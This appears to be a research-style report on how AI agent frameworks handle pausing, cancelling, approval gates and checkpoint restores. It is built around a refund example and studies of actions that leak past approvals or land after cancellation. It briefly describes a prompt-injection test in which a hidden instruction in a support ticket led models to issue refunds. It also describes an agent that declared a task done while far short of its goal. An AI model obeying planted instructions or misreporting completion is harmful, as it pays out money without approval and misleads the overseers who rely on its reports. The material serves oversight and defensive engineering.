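A rule that depends on the model can end a run too early. In a simulated telecom support task, the agent had to bring a customer's connection to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5, declared the task done, and the harness stopped. In the kettle shop, the same mistake would leave some buyers without a refund.

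Wang and colleagues also had models label their progress during telecom support conversations. GPT-5.5 named the right stage in about one in nine checks midway through a task and in 87% of checks after the task was complete. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right in every midway check, once the researchers had removed extra formatting from its replies, but in only 48% of checks after completion. All of its errors after completion placed the task at an earlier stage. These labels did not control when the runs ended, but a harness that used them as its stopping rule could have kept Astra working after it had finished.

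Step limits stop runs that do not end by themselves. The default is 5 iterations in Semantic Kernel, 20 steps in Vercel's AI SDK and 500 in the coding agent OpenHands. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer can set a maximum number of turns, and OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that exceeding it ends the run with an error. Since one turn can contain several tool calls, an agent limited to ten turns could still issue more than ten refunds. The developer can also replace the error with a prepared final answer, which spares the customer an error message but may hide from staff that the run reached its limit.

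When an agent has used up its tool steps, LiveKit Agents, a framework for voice assistants, forbids further tool calls and asks the model for a reply in words. This restricts the run instead of cancelling it, so the kettle agent would issue no more refunds but would still send a message about how far it had got.

Some frameworks also cap the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists cost limits among the controls in its Claude Agent SDK. Such a cap is useful against endless loops but does little to limit the money an agent handles, because a single model reply can cost less than a cent and request an €80 refund. The shop would need a separate limit on refunds, enforced by the refund tool or the payment processor.

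A run's recorded status may not give the true reason it ended. In OpenHands, a reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the software defines as having completed the task. OpenHands has a separate status, "stuck", for runs that cannot proceed, but a run that stops halfway through its work because the agent replied without a tool call is still marked "finished".

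## Does a paused or cancelled run stop acting?

A wrong status is more dangerous when the software reports that a run has paused or ended but the run keeps acting. In *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), Khan tested six widely used frameworks for this failure, apparently the first such comparison. All six let at least one action through after a stop.

### Four conditions for a real stop

Khan starts from what people expect when they press "pause", "reject" or "cancel", and turns it into four conditions.

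1. While a run waits for a decision, no gated side effect takes place. If a colleague is still reading the request to refund €80, the money stays where it is.
2. A rejected action never happens, even if the harness submits it again.
3. Each action happens at most once, so resuming the run does not pay the same buyer twice.
4. Nothing takes effect after the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout.

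Khan judges these conditions at the commit point. A refund tool can keep computing after a cancellation without breaking the fourth condition, as long as the refund never goes through. The conditions also don't limit how long a run can wait, so a run that pauses and never resumes satisfies all four.

### Tests without a model

In the framework tests, Khan replaced the model with a script that always produces the same tool calls. The tests could then check whether the framework lets a risky combination of actions through, without depending on whether a model requests it. Each side effect was only an entry in a log, which Khan compared with what the framework had reported to the caller. A stop had failed if an entry appeared after the caller had received notice of a cancellation. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

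The six frameworks were LangGraph (version 1.2.7), its JavaScript counterpart LangGraph.js (1.4.7), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI (1.15.1). Khan chose them partly because they run work in parallel in different ways, so a failure that appears in several of them is unlikely to be a bug in one scheduler.

Khan excluded CrewAI from the approval results because its human review comes too late to count as a gate, but kept it in the cancellation and timeout results.

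### A gate holds only its own branch

Suppose one reply from the model contains two tool calls, one to refund a customer €80 and one to email the customer that the money is on its way. The shop requires approval for refunds above €40 but not for emails. The harness starts both calls in parallel, so the email is sent while the refund waits for approval. A colleague sees that the run is paused, rejects the refund, and later finds out that the customer was promised €80 in writing.

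Khan calls this a sibling leak and reproduced it in all five implementations that have a gate before execution. In each, rejecting the request came too late to prevent the parallel action.

A person could not stop the parallel action by deciding faster, because it finishes in the same step that raises the pause, before the framework returns control to the program that shows the person the request. Khan tried five pause lengths on LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, and the action took effect in all 20 trials at each length. In a separate demonstration, the parallel tool sent a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

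Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, in case the hand-built tests had used an unlucky arrangement. Each workflow had three to eight nodes, including one randomly placed approval gate and one to three nodes with side effects. Whether an action leaked depended entirely on its position relative to the gate.

| Position of the action | Actions that took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
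| Parallel branch, same round as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph stops the whole graph, but only when the current round ends. Until then, an interrupt pauses only the branch that triggered it. In *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a contributor says that an interrupt cannot pause just part of a run, and that a developer with many long tasks should give each task its own run. The claim about interrupts is correct only from the next round onwards.

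Based on the third row, the developer could fix the kettle shop's problem by placing the email node after the refund node, so that the email cannot go out until someone has approved the refund. Making the agent do one thing at a time would be less reliable, because the model could send the email first and request the refund afterwards. The customer would then be promised a refund before anyone had approved it, even though this would not be a leak in Khan's sense.

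The random workflows were all simple trees, in which branches split but never rejoin. Khan ran them only on LangGraph, so the evidence for the other frameworks is a small number of hand-built cases.

### Is it a fault?

Khan argues that a framework has three options when a gate and another action share a step. It can hold every action in that step until the decision arrives, which gives up the speed of parallel work. It can let the other actions go ahead, which is the leak. Or it can send every action through a component, inside or outside the framework, that tracks pending decisions and does not follow the step's schedule. All five implementations with a gate take the second option.

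The argument holds if parallel actions can take effect independently and a gate suspends only its own branch. It does not show that the second option is wrong. Each random workflow had exactly one gate, and the actions that leaked were not behind it. A developer who wants approval for refunds can get it by putting the gate in the refund's own path, since the gate held for all 363 actions behind it.

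Khan replies that people who attach an approval to an irreversible action expect the action to wait for them and are not thinking about how a scheduler orders parallel work. Khan also accepts that unrelated branches should keep running during a pause. However, only the developer knows which branches are unrelated, because the framework can't distinguish them from related ones. For example, an email promising the €80 should wait for the decision about the €80, but a €40 refund to a different buyer, which the shop's rules allow without approval, should probably go ahead.

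The vendors' degree of fault also depends on what they promised. LangChain describes interrupts as a way to "pause graph execution", and Microsoft describes executors that wait for a response "before proceeding with the workflow execution". Strands Agents, a framework that Khan did not test, similarly describes an agent that "stops its loop and returns control to the user". A reader could easily take any of these to mean that nothing else happens during the pause.

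OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that when a tool call needs review, the run records an interruption "instead of executing the tool". This covers only the call under review, so the behaviour Khan measured in the OpenAI SDK is consistent with it. Khan's argument that the contract was broken is therefore stronger against LangGraph than against the OpenAI SDK, even though both leaked in the same way.

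### Actions that land after a cancellation or timeout

The employee might also cancel the run while the refund tool is working. Where the framework allowed it, Khan tested this with both an asynchronous tool and a blocking tool on a worker thread, and also tested runs that exceeded a deadline.

| Framework | Cancelled during a blocking tool | Cancelled during an asynchronous tool | After a timeout |
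|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action lands | Action stops | Action lands |
| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Action lands | Action lands |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action lands | No result | Action stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action lands | Action stops | Action lands |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action lands | Action stops | Action stops; the SDK refuses time limits on blocking tools |
| CrewAI | Action lands | No result | Action lands before CrewAI reports the timeout |

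In all five Python frameworks, a blocking tool completed its action after the caller received notice of the cancellation. LlamaIndex's own function for cancelling a run raises its signal inside the workflow and does not reach the worker thread. Asynchronous tools stopped properly in the three Python frameworks for which Khan reports a result. The same logic kept running in LangGraph.js because JavaScript cannot interrupt a pending result.

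The employee would see the same "cancelled" message in every case. Whether another €80 goes out depends on how a developer wrote the refund tool, perhaps years earlier and for a different program.

The timeout results vary more. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, as their documentation suggests. Their timeout failures are therefore partly due to this workaround. CrewAI has its own time limit, but it reports the timeout only after the overdue work has finished. No action takes effect after the report, but the employee waits past the deadline and the refund still goes out.

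LlamaIndex and the OpenAI SDK avoided late actions, so these are not inevitable in agent frameworks. The SDK does not allow time limits on blocking tools, which Khan considers a sound design.

Khan regards late actions as less serious than the sibling leak because the damage is usually limited to one action already in progress. For the kettle agent, that would mean one more wrong refund, though it could mean many if the developer wrote a tool that pays a whole list of buyers in one call.

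The second condition failed wherever the first did, since a rejection cannot undo what has already happened. The third failed only in the two versions of LangGraph, which rerun the interrupted node when they resume.

### How often do live models trigger the leak?

A script can request two actions at once every time. Khan ran several experiments to find out how often real models do it.

The first used ten tasks that Khan wrote, each with one consequential tool, such as a transfer, and two harmless lookup tools. Khan ran each task 100 times per model and counted the runs in which the model requested the consequential action in the same reply as a lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

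The rates behind these averages varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task. Claude combined them in 34 of 100 runs of the transfer task but never in the clean-up task.

How often a model combined the calls also depended on the route used to reach it. Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, but did so 8% of the time when Khan used the provider Together AI. Khan suspected the route because Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models had not combined even two harmless lookups in 90 trials through OpenRouter, whereas GPT-4o had in 12 of 15. A company could therefore change its exposure by switching providers, without changing its model or code.

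In the second experiment, Khan connected live models to a real LangGraph workflow and ran three tasks known to provoke the combination, 100 times each.

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

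Whenever a model produced the combination, the action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o gave similar results on two other frameworks, with 121 leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

Newer models have superseded all four. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, account for 189 of the 215 leaks. The 18% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do, although the frameworks' part in the leak does not depend on the model.

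Khan's workflow design further limits what the figure shows. The approval request was on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action could run without approval. The models had actually requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. If the gate had been on the consequential tool itself, as the shop's is on refunds, the lookup would have run during the pause and the refund would have waited. The 215 runs show how often models create an opening in a workflow that can leak, but not how often a refund would run without approval when the refund tool itself is gated.

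A more realistic danger is a reply with two consequential actions, such as refunding a customer and emailing them about it, when only one of the actions has a gate. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs of this kind, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and it requested both actions in a single reply in all 500 runs.

### When nobody wrote the task to provoke a leak

Khan also tested GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, other researchers' benchmark of retail and airline customer-service conversations. Across 431 replies with tool calls, the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. In 71 replies they requested an action that would need approval, and none of those replies also contained a harmless lookup.

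GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 replies of this kind, while Claude never did. Khan concludes that the everyday gap is severe when it occurs but rare because of the models' habits. No framework enforces those habits. Tasks that call for several consequential actions are also common in the benchmark, where the reference solutions need at least two in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

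τ-bench's standard agent happens to contain a crude safeguard. It keeps only the first tool call in each reply and discards the rest, so Khan had to record the models' requests before that happened. A developer could copy the idea, at the cost of a slower agent.

An attacker can also make the combination more likely. Khan gave four models a support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama 3.3 in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 cases the refund went through during the pause, and rejecting it later had no effect. Here too the refund ran in parallel with the gate, so a gate on the refund tool itself should have held it. A shop that relies on its model's usually cautious behavior would have no protection against such a ticket.

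### What users have reported

Khan searched the six frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of failed stops, all for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern actions that ran again when a run resumed, five concern parallel approvals, and two concern cancellation.

The five reports about parallel approvals concern approvals that the framework failed to keep apart or match to the right request. None describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding. Khan suggests that people may not notice such a leak, or may blame the tool for it. That is plausible, since the colleague who rejects the €80 refund may never see the email. But reports would be just as rare if the leak hardly ever happened, so we can't tell from the collection how common it is.

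The two cancellation reports are closer to what Khan measured. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow kept running after the user cancelled it. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after being cancelled or timing out. LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout test, so passing evidently does not guarantee that every tool a developer might write will stop.

Khan also found users asking how to stop a running agent at all. Most of the reports come from LangGraph, which has the largest public tracker of the six. This probably reflects LangGraph's popularity more than its quality.

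### What has changed since July 2026

LangGraph's maintainers were already working on related problems. In January 2026 they closed three bugs in which parallel approvals went to the wrong place. They also merged a partial fix for a node that runs again after a person has answered only one of its two questions. When Khan wrote, a request to improve the general handling of several pending approvals was still open. No maintainer appears to have replied publicly to the paper.

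In November 2026, LangChain's guide to interrupts still described them as pausing the graph and did not warn that a parallel branch without a gate keeps acting.

LangChain's guide advises developers to recheck outside information after a long pause, before they carry out the action. If the €80 refund request waits overnight, for example, a colleague may refund the customer by hand, and approving the request would then pay the customer twice.

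The other piece of advice covers approvals in an outside system. The graph submits a job to that system and pauses. When someone resumes the graph, it treats the response only as a sign that the person has returned, and checks the outside system to see whether the job is approved. The refund therefore waits for the outside system's decision, whatever the graph's other branches do. This protects only the actions that go through that system, so the email would have to go through it too.

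Cancellation generally works the same way in later releases. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the documentation and code of newer versions, including LangGraph 1.2.16, OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 and CrewAI 1.15.28, and describe stopping work in progress as mostly cooperative. Cancelling a LangGraph run stops its worker, but a tool call may already have started. The OpenAI SDK still does not stop synchronous tools. The only control they classify as forced is killing a process, as Microsoft's older AutoGen framework does with the program that runs an agent's code. They did not repeat Khan's tests, but their review suggests the same weakness.

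Zhan and colleagues also list a hook in CrewAI that runs before each tool call. A developer could use it to build the approval gate that Khan found missing, although some errors in the hook let the call go ahead.

Some vendors are more open about the limits of cancellation than about those of pauses. Zhan and colleagues quote the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, as saying that the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A shop that connects its refund tool through this protocol can therefore know in advance that pressing "cancel" may not stop a refund.

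Khan, the study's sole author, also built SoundGate, a gate outside the framework meant to repair these failures, so an independent repeat of the tests would be valuable. The basic mechanism is easy to check because the framework tests need no model and Khan has provided the scripts and logs for review. Nobody has measured how often the mechanism causes harm in real deployments.

Agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers are also untested, because Khan could not examine them from outside. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, asks the user to confirm before it takes a consequential action, but it is unknown whether actions running in parallel wait for the user's answer.

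## What is lost when an agent is stopped midway, and what can be restored?

Suppose the employee stops the kettle agent halfway down the list and, this time, no further refunds go out. The shop still has to correct the amount and pay the remaining buyers. It can restart the job, resume it from a saved point or finish it by hand, but each option needs information that the stop may have destroyed.

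### What a stopped agent leaves behind

An agent's state has several parts, often stored in different places. The conversation and plan record what the agent has read and done and which buyer comes next. Long-term memory, often a separate database, holds notes that the agent keeps from one run to the next. Many agents also work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and running processes, where the kettle agent might keep a spreadsheet of buyers. Open sessions and credentials connect the agent to other services. The refunds and emails are changes in outside systems, and they remain whatever happens to the agent.

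What the shop can recover depends on how the agent stopped and what had saved its state. The last column covers durable-execution engines, which run a program as a series of recorded steps.

| Kind of state | After a forced kill | Framework checkpoint | Virtual-machine image | Durable-execution engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and plan | Gone, unless the harness saved them | Kept up to the last save | Kept if the harness runs inside the machine | Rebuilt from the recorded steps |
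| Long-term memory | Kept if it is in a separate database | Kept by some frameworks | Kept if it is inside the machine | Only what a step recorded |
| Sandbox files | Kept if the disk survives | Usually missing | Kept if the image includes the disk | Missing |
| Running processes | Gone | Missing | Kept | Missing |
| Sessions and credentials | Connections close; credentials stay valid | Connections missing; saved credentials return | Both return, but the other side may have closed the connection | Connections missing; recorded credentials return |
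| Changes in outside systems | Remain | Remain, perhaps with no record | Remain, perhaps with no record | Remain, with a record of each completed step |

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems that save checkpoints. The frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI save their own state, such as messages and finished tasks. Cline, a coding agent, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent, save project files, although Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB. E2B, a sandbox provider, can save a whole sandbox, including its files, memory and running processes.

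An agent's files and process memory need to be restored together. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that if only the files are restored, a running process still holds in memory file contents that no longer exist, and if only the process is restored, it works on files that have changed since the checkpoint. In their tests on coding tasks, E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save both and 425 to restore them. Their own system, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. It took about 11 milliseconds to save and about 2 to restore.

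Fast saving matters because a harness that can save after every action loses little work when someone kills it. A slower method in the same tests copied the files and then repeated the agent's earlier actions to rebuild the rest, which took 14.2 seconds. For the kettle agent, that method would also reissue the earlier refunds.

*TenonAgent* (2026) avoids saving processes by removing a sandbox only when the current action has ended completely and later actions don't depend on a background program, an open connection or anything in memory. An operator could use the same conditions to choose a safe moment for a planned stop.

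### When the restored parts do not fit together

Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for differences that could change the task's outcome.

| System | Needed state was missing | Saved parts came from different moments | Outside world had changed | Rerun took a different course | Record of an outside action was lost |
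|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

Restoring E2B's complete image removed both kinds of internal mismatch, but the model still acted differently in about half the runs. Hermes restores the chosen files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, and Cline lets the user restore files and task history separately. With either agent, the history can therefore still include a passed test on file versions that are no longer there.

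These figures count hazards, not actual harm, and the systems save their state at different moments, so the table does not rank them. The last column probably understates the risk for a refund agent such as the kettle agent, because most of the benchmark tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, while almost all of the kettle agent's important actions happen in someone else's system.

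### How one refund becomes two

Suppose one step in the shop's workflow refunds €40 for a kettle, asks a colleague whether to add €10 for postage, and pays the €10 if the colleague agrees. The agent pays the €40 and the run pauses. When the colleague approves, LangGraph restarts the step from its first line, as it does after any interrupt. The agent pays €40 again, receives the answer and pays €10, so the customer receives €90 instead of €50.

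A framework that stores completed results would save the first refund as finished work. After the approval it would reuse that result and pay only the €10, for a total of €50.

Khan tested this with a scripted action placed before an approval, and counted how often the action ran.

| Framework | Times the action ran |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | 2 |
| LangGraph.js | 2 |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | 1 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 1 |
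| OpenAI Agents SDK | 1 |
| CrewAI | Not tested |

Microsoft's framework also passed when Khan restored the checkpoint in a new process. LlamaIndex's result applies only to a step that had already finished. Khan could not test CrewAI because the version in the study could not save a crew with tools.

LangGraph repeats only the step that paused. In Khan's 1,000 random workflows, the paused step reran every time, but every action in a completed step ran only once. Putting the €40 refund in its own step would therefore fix the problem in the postage example.

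It would not protect the shop from a badly timed crash. LangGraph saves the results of completed work separately from the checkpoint that follows, and Khan found that even "sync" mode doesn't guarantee that the results are saved first, so if the program crashes while saving the checkpoint, they may not have reached the disk. After a crash at exactly the same point, one machine recovered correctly, while another ran the step again and duplicated its side effects. Several other developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed code changes would make LangGraph save the results first.

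Users have reported repeated actions more widely than Khan's table might suggest. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints about tool side effects in 12 frameworks and coding tools. The complaints include repeated emails from CrewAI, repeated charges in the automation tool n8n, and repeated function calls in the OpenAI Agents SDK, which passed Khan's test. Some of these repeats come from ordinary retries, so a framework that handles pauses correctly can still repeat an action.

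### What a durable-execution engine changes

Temporal, a widely used durable-execution engine, separates the workflow, which decides what to do next, from activities, which do the work. The engine logs each activity's result. After a crash, it reruns the workflow code from the beginning but supplies the logged results instead of repeating the activities.

Khan ran four tests on Temporal, allowing each activity only one attempt so that automatic retries could not affect the results.

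| Test | Result on Temporal |
|---|---|
| An action before a pause, then a restart | The action happened once |
| A parallel action while the workflow waited for approval | The action took effect, and a later rejection could not prevent it |
| Cancellation during a blocking activity | The action took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation |
| An activity that ran past its deadline | The action took effect after the caller had seen the timeout |

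In the first test, Khan shut down the program running the workflow, turned off its cache and started a new program that had to replay the whole history. The log prevented the repetition but did not affect the other three problems, because recording a refund does not stop it from being issued.

Cancellation worked when the activity sent heartbeats, regular signals that it was still running. Temporal delivers a cancellation request in its reply to a heartbeat, so an activity that never sends one never receives the request. Temporal documents this behaviour, and it does not guarantee that waiting for approval in one branch will pause the others. Khan therefore does not claim that Temporal violates its guarantees, but another refund would still go out after the employee pressed "cancel".

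Khan recommends such engines for new systems but notes that moving an existing agent to one means rewriting its control flow. Even with such an engine, the log protects only the results recorded in it. If the refund tool crashes after the payment processor accepts a refund but before Temporal records it, a retry can pay the buyer twice.

### Why saving at a different moment does not help

Changing the order of events does not close that gap. If the harness pays a refund before saving a record of it, a crash in between leaves no record, and the resumed agent pays again. If it saves the record first, a crash before payment leaves a record of a refund that never happened, and the buyer gets nothing.

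Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows to compare saving after an action with saving before it. Each workflow made a payment, sent a message or changed an online resource. They interrupted every workflow between the action and the save, then resumed it from the latest checkpoint. Recovery failed in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the save came first. These are not everyday failure rates, because the researchers forced each failure at the worst moment. The results do show that a developer can avoid either double payments or missing payments by choosing the order, but not both.

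### Letting the processor recognise a repeat

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time a program sends the same request. If the shop labels a refund "refund-order-1047" and sends the request twice, a processor that supports such keys pays only once. This works even when the shop has lost its own record.

The difficulty is choosing the label. Khan describes three options:

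- **A name for the action**, such as the word "refund" and the order number. It survives a restart because the same code produces the same name.
- **A code computed from the request's contents**. It stays the same only if the contents do.
- **The framework's own ID for the tool call**. Some frameworks may issue a new ID when they run the step again, which removes the protection.

A name can also be too broad. If a customer returns two kettles from order 1047 on different days, the second refund looks like a repeat of the first. In Khan's design the second refund would fail visibly, which is easier to fix than an unnoticed double payment.

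Unlike an ordinary program, an agent may write a slightly different request after a restore if the harness asks the model again. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code, running on the Qwen3-32B model, made transfers through a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The model generated a new reference number after each restore, so the bank paid twice in all 10 trials, compared with none of the 10 trials without a restore.

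Turning off the randomness in the model's word choice doesn't fully solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output. The shop's own code, not the model, should therefore create the key from the order number. A key computed from the whole request would be riskier, since rewording a note to the customer would change it.

Zheng and colleagues propose a second safeguard, a log kept outside the agent that records every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a separate model would compare each new call with the log. If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, the system would return the earlier result instead of running the call. If the recipient or amount differs, the system would block the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. They had not built the system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes.

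The shop could use a simpler arrangement called a transactional outbox. In a single operation, its database would save both the agent's progress and an instruction to pay the refund, so neither could exist without the other. Another program would then send the instruction to the processor. That program can also crash after sending, so it still needs an idempotency key.

### Undoing what the agent did

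These safeguards prevent repeats, but they do not recover the extra €40 from customers who have already received €80. Databases handle a similar problem with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. The task commits only if it meets its conditions; otherwise, the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them.

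The shop's condition might be that no buyer receives more than the purchase price. If the system held every refund until the end, it could discard the whole batch when the check failed, before any money moved, but the first buyer would have to wait until the last refund was ready. If the system sent refunds as it went, it would have to compensate for the wrong ones.

A saga, a method database researchers proposed in 1987, splits a long task into small transactions and gives each one a compensating action that undoes its effects. According to *SagaLLM* (2025), which applies sagas to teams of agents, a compensating action needs an inverse operation, certain preconditions and saved information. For an €80 refund, the inverse is an €80 charge. The preconditions include a valid card and permission to charge it, and the saved information includes the order number and the processor's reference.

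Stopping a shop's agent after it issues a refund can take away what it needs to correct a mistake. Restoring an earlier checkpoint may erase the refund's reference number, and without that number the agent can neither confirm nor reverse the refund. If an employee has revoked the agent's credential for the payment processor, the agent cannot charge the customer to recover the money either, so the shop needs another authorised way to make corrections.

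An agent can try to work out the compensating actions itself, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against relying on this. Retries make the history longer and more confusing, which makes the model more likely to err. The paper criticises SagaLLM for using model prompts to find the compensating action and its inputs. For refunds, ordinary code seems better, because a wrong correction would charge a customer who has already been affected by one mistake.

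Some actions cannot be undone. The shop cannot unsend an email that promised €80, and an apology does not remove the original. The practical answer is to put such actions last and require approval immediately before them. Some payments allow this because they have two phases, an authorisation that reserves the money and a capture that takes it. Khan suggests requiring approval for whichever phase cannot be reversed. If the reviewer rejects the capture, someone still has to release the authorisation.

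### Going back to an earlier point

Undoing an agent's actions is much easier inside the sandbox. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a stuck agent return to an earlier checkpoint, with its conversation and files restored together. The agent also receives a summary of what went wrong.

In a test on 82 long engineering tasks, an agent that carried on after each failure completed 62.2% with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. AgentRewind did better with both models. It also beat both starting again with notes from earlier attempts and having a safety checker review each action.

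The shop could likewise return the kettle agent to the last checkpoint before the €80 error and keep the earlier work. But AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the agent goes back from buyer 150 to buyer 100, the refunds in between stay paid, but its restored history lists them as still to do. The summary might mention them, but the shop would do better to check the processor's records before letting the agent continue.

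### Resuming into a changed world

A complete checkpoint can still be out of date. If a customer closes an account or the shop changes its returns policy while the kettle agent is paused, the agent resumes with the old information.

In the systems they reviewed, Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism that rechecks such facts after a restore. They also found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when someone read them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If the kettle agent plans to refund "everyone who has complained so far", the phrase covers more people on Tuesday than on Monday. Wu and colleagues recommend saving exact times, versions and identities instead.

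Information can go stale even when only one part of the system is waiting. Khan points out that holding back an action does not stop other branches from reading data and making plans. While one sub-agent's refund to a buyer awaits approval, another might read that the buyer is still owed money and prepare a second payment.

Permissions are a more serious case because a checkpoint may contain a single-use approval code that the agent has since used. In two trials by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it again both times. When the service kept its own list of used codes, it rejected every reuse. *Agent libOS* (2026), an experimental runtime for agents, addresses part of this problem. When it starts a new branch from a checkpoint, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that have expired or been revoked.

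A faithful restore can also bring back the original fault. If the agent doubled the refund because of a line in its instructions, that line is in the checkpoint too, along with a history in which €80 refunds look normal. Unless the employee corrects the saved state or chooses a checkpoint from before the error, the agent will probably repeat the error.

### Keeping the evidence

The shop also needs to find out why the agent paid €80, but a forced kill erases whatever was only in memory, which may include the evidence. Going back to a checkpoint can also erase evidence. AgentRewind, for example, deletes files created after the chosen point, including any that contained the faulty calculation.

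*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists the inability to tell which tool call or decision caused a failure as one of the main threats to an agent system. The runtime it describes records structured events and a trace that staff can replay. Outside records alone may not reveal a duplicate payment, because, as Zheng and colleagues note, two payments with different reference numbers can each look legitimate. An investigator may have to compare them with the agent's history.

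When Agent libOS restores a checkpoint, it keeps its records of model activity, human decisions and outside effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes records that also reveal tampering and remain useful when some are missing. Such records help the shop correct its mistake, and the law may require the shop to keep them.

If the shop's sandbox can save a full image, the employee should first revoke the agent's processor credential so that no new refunds go out, then save the image before killing anything. E2B lets the original sandbox continue after saving the image, so the employee must still stop it. The image may contain customer data and working credentials, so the shop should restrict access to it and replace those credentials before anyone starts a copy.

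## Can one agent be stopped or restricted without stopping the others?

Revoking a shared processor credential cuts off every agent and employee using it, so whether the employee can stop just one agent depends heavily on how the shop set up its agents before anything went wrong.

### From one tool call to a whole model

| Scope of the stop | What the operator must identify | What may stop by mistake if they cannot |
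|---|---|---|
| One tool call | The call's ID and its arguments | The rest of the run, including correct refunds |
| One run or session | The run's ID and the job it belongs to | The agent's other runs |
| One agent | An identity that only this agent uses | Every agent and person sharing its credential |
| One tool, for all agents | The tool and every route to it | Other tools on the same server |
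| One customer account | The account the agent works for | Other customers of the same service |
| One model | The model and the users the stop should cover | Users outside the target group, as in the Fable 5 withdrawal |

When operators can't tell which agent or action to stop, they usually have to stop others as well. An employee who knows which refund is wrong only has to reject that call, but if the employee can't tell which agent is requesting the refunds, the shop may have to withdraw the refund tool from all of them.

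MintMCP sells a gateway, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before passing it on. One toggle stops a customer's whole account by making the gateway reject every tool call, whether from an agent or a person. Open sessions fail at their next request. An agent that can reach a tool without going through the gateway could keep using that tool.

### Why each agent needs its own identity

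If the shop's agents share a key, the payment processor cannot distinguish their requests. It can only accept or refuse the key, so it cannot stop one agent without stopping the others. Its records also won't show which agent asked for €80. To tell the agents apart, the processor needs each agent's name in something the agent cannot alter, such as a signed credential. If the agents wrote their own names in their requests, a faulty or hijacked agent could write another agent's name.

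Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that an agent should also have a separate identity from the person who launched it. Otherwise, blocking the agent locks out the employee trying to deal with it.

Microsoft Entra, an identity management service, gives each newer agent its own identity and groups similar agents under a "blueprint". In an example from Microsoft, a company creates separate sales agents for large firms, small firms and startups from one blueprint. An administrator can disable all of them or revoke one permission for the whole group. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to disable a single agent or block every agent identity in the organisation.

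Some agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools have no agent identity and appear as ordinary applications, so a block on all agent identities would probably miss them. Disabling is safer than deleting in an emergency, because when an administrator deletes a blueprint, Entra deletes every agent identity under it, and Microsoft allows only 30 days to undo this.

Agents with separate identities can still depend on one credential. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint gains access to every agent identity under it. Disabling one agent would not stop the attacker from acting as the others, so the administrator would have to deal with the blueprint.

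An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant it to have, such as a password written into old code. Help Net Security's *Orchid Security targets AI agent risk with drift detection and kill switches* (2026) reports Orchid's estimate that 57% of enterprise identity is "unseen and unmanaged". Orchid sells a product for this problem, so the figure warrants caution. But one forgotten key to the payment processor would be enough to defeat a selective stop at the shop.

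### The gap after revocation

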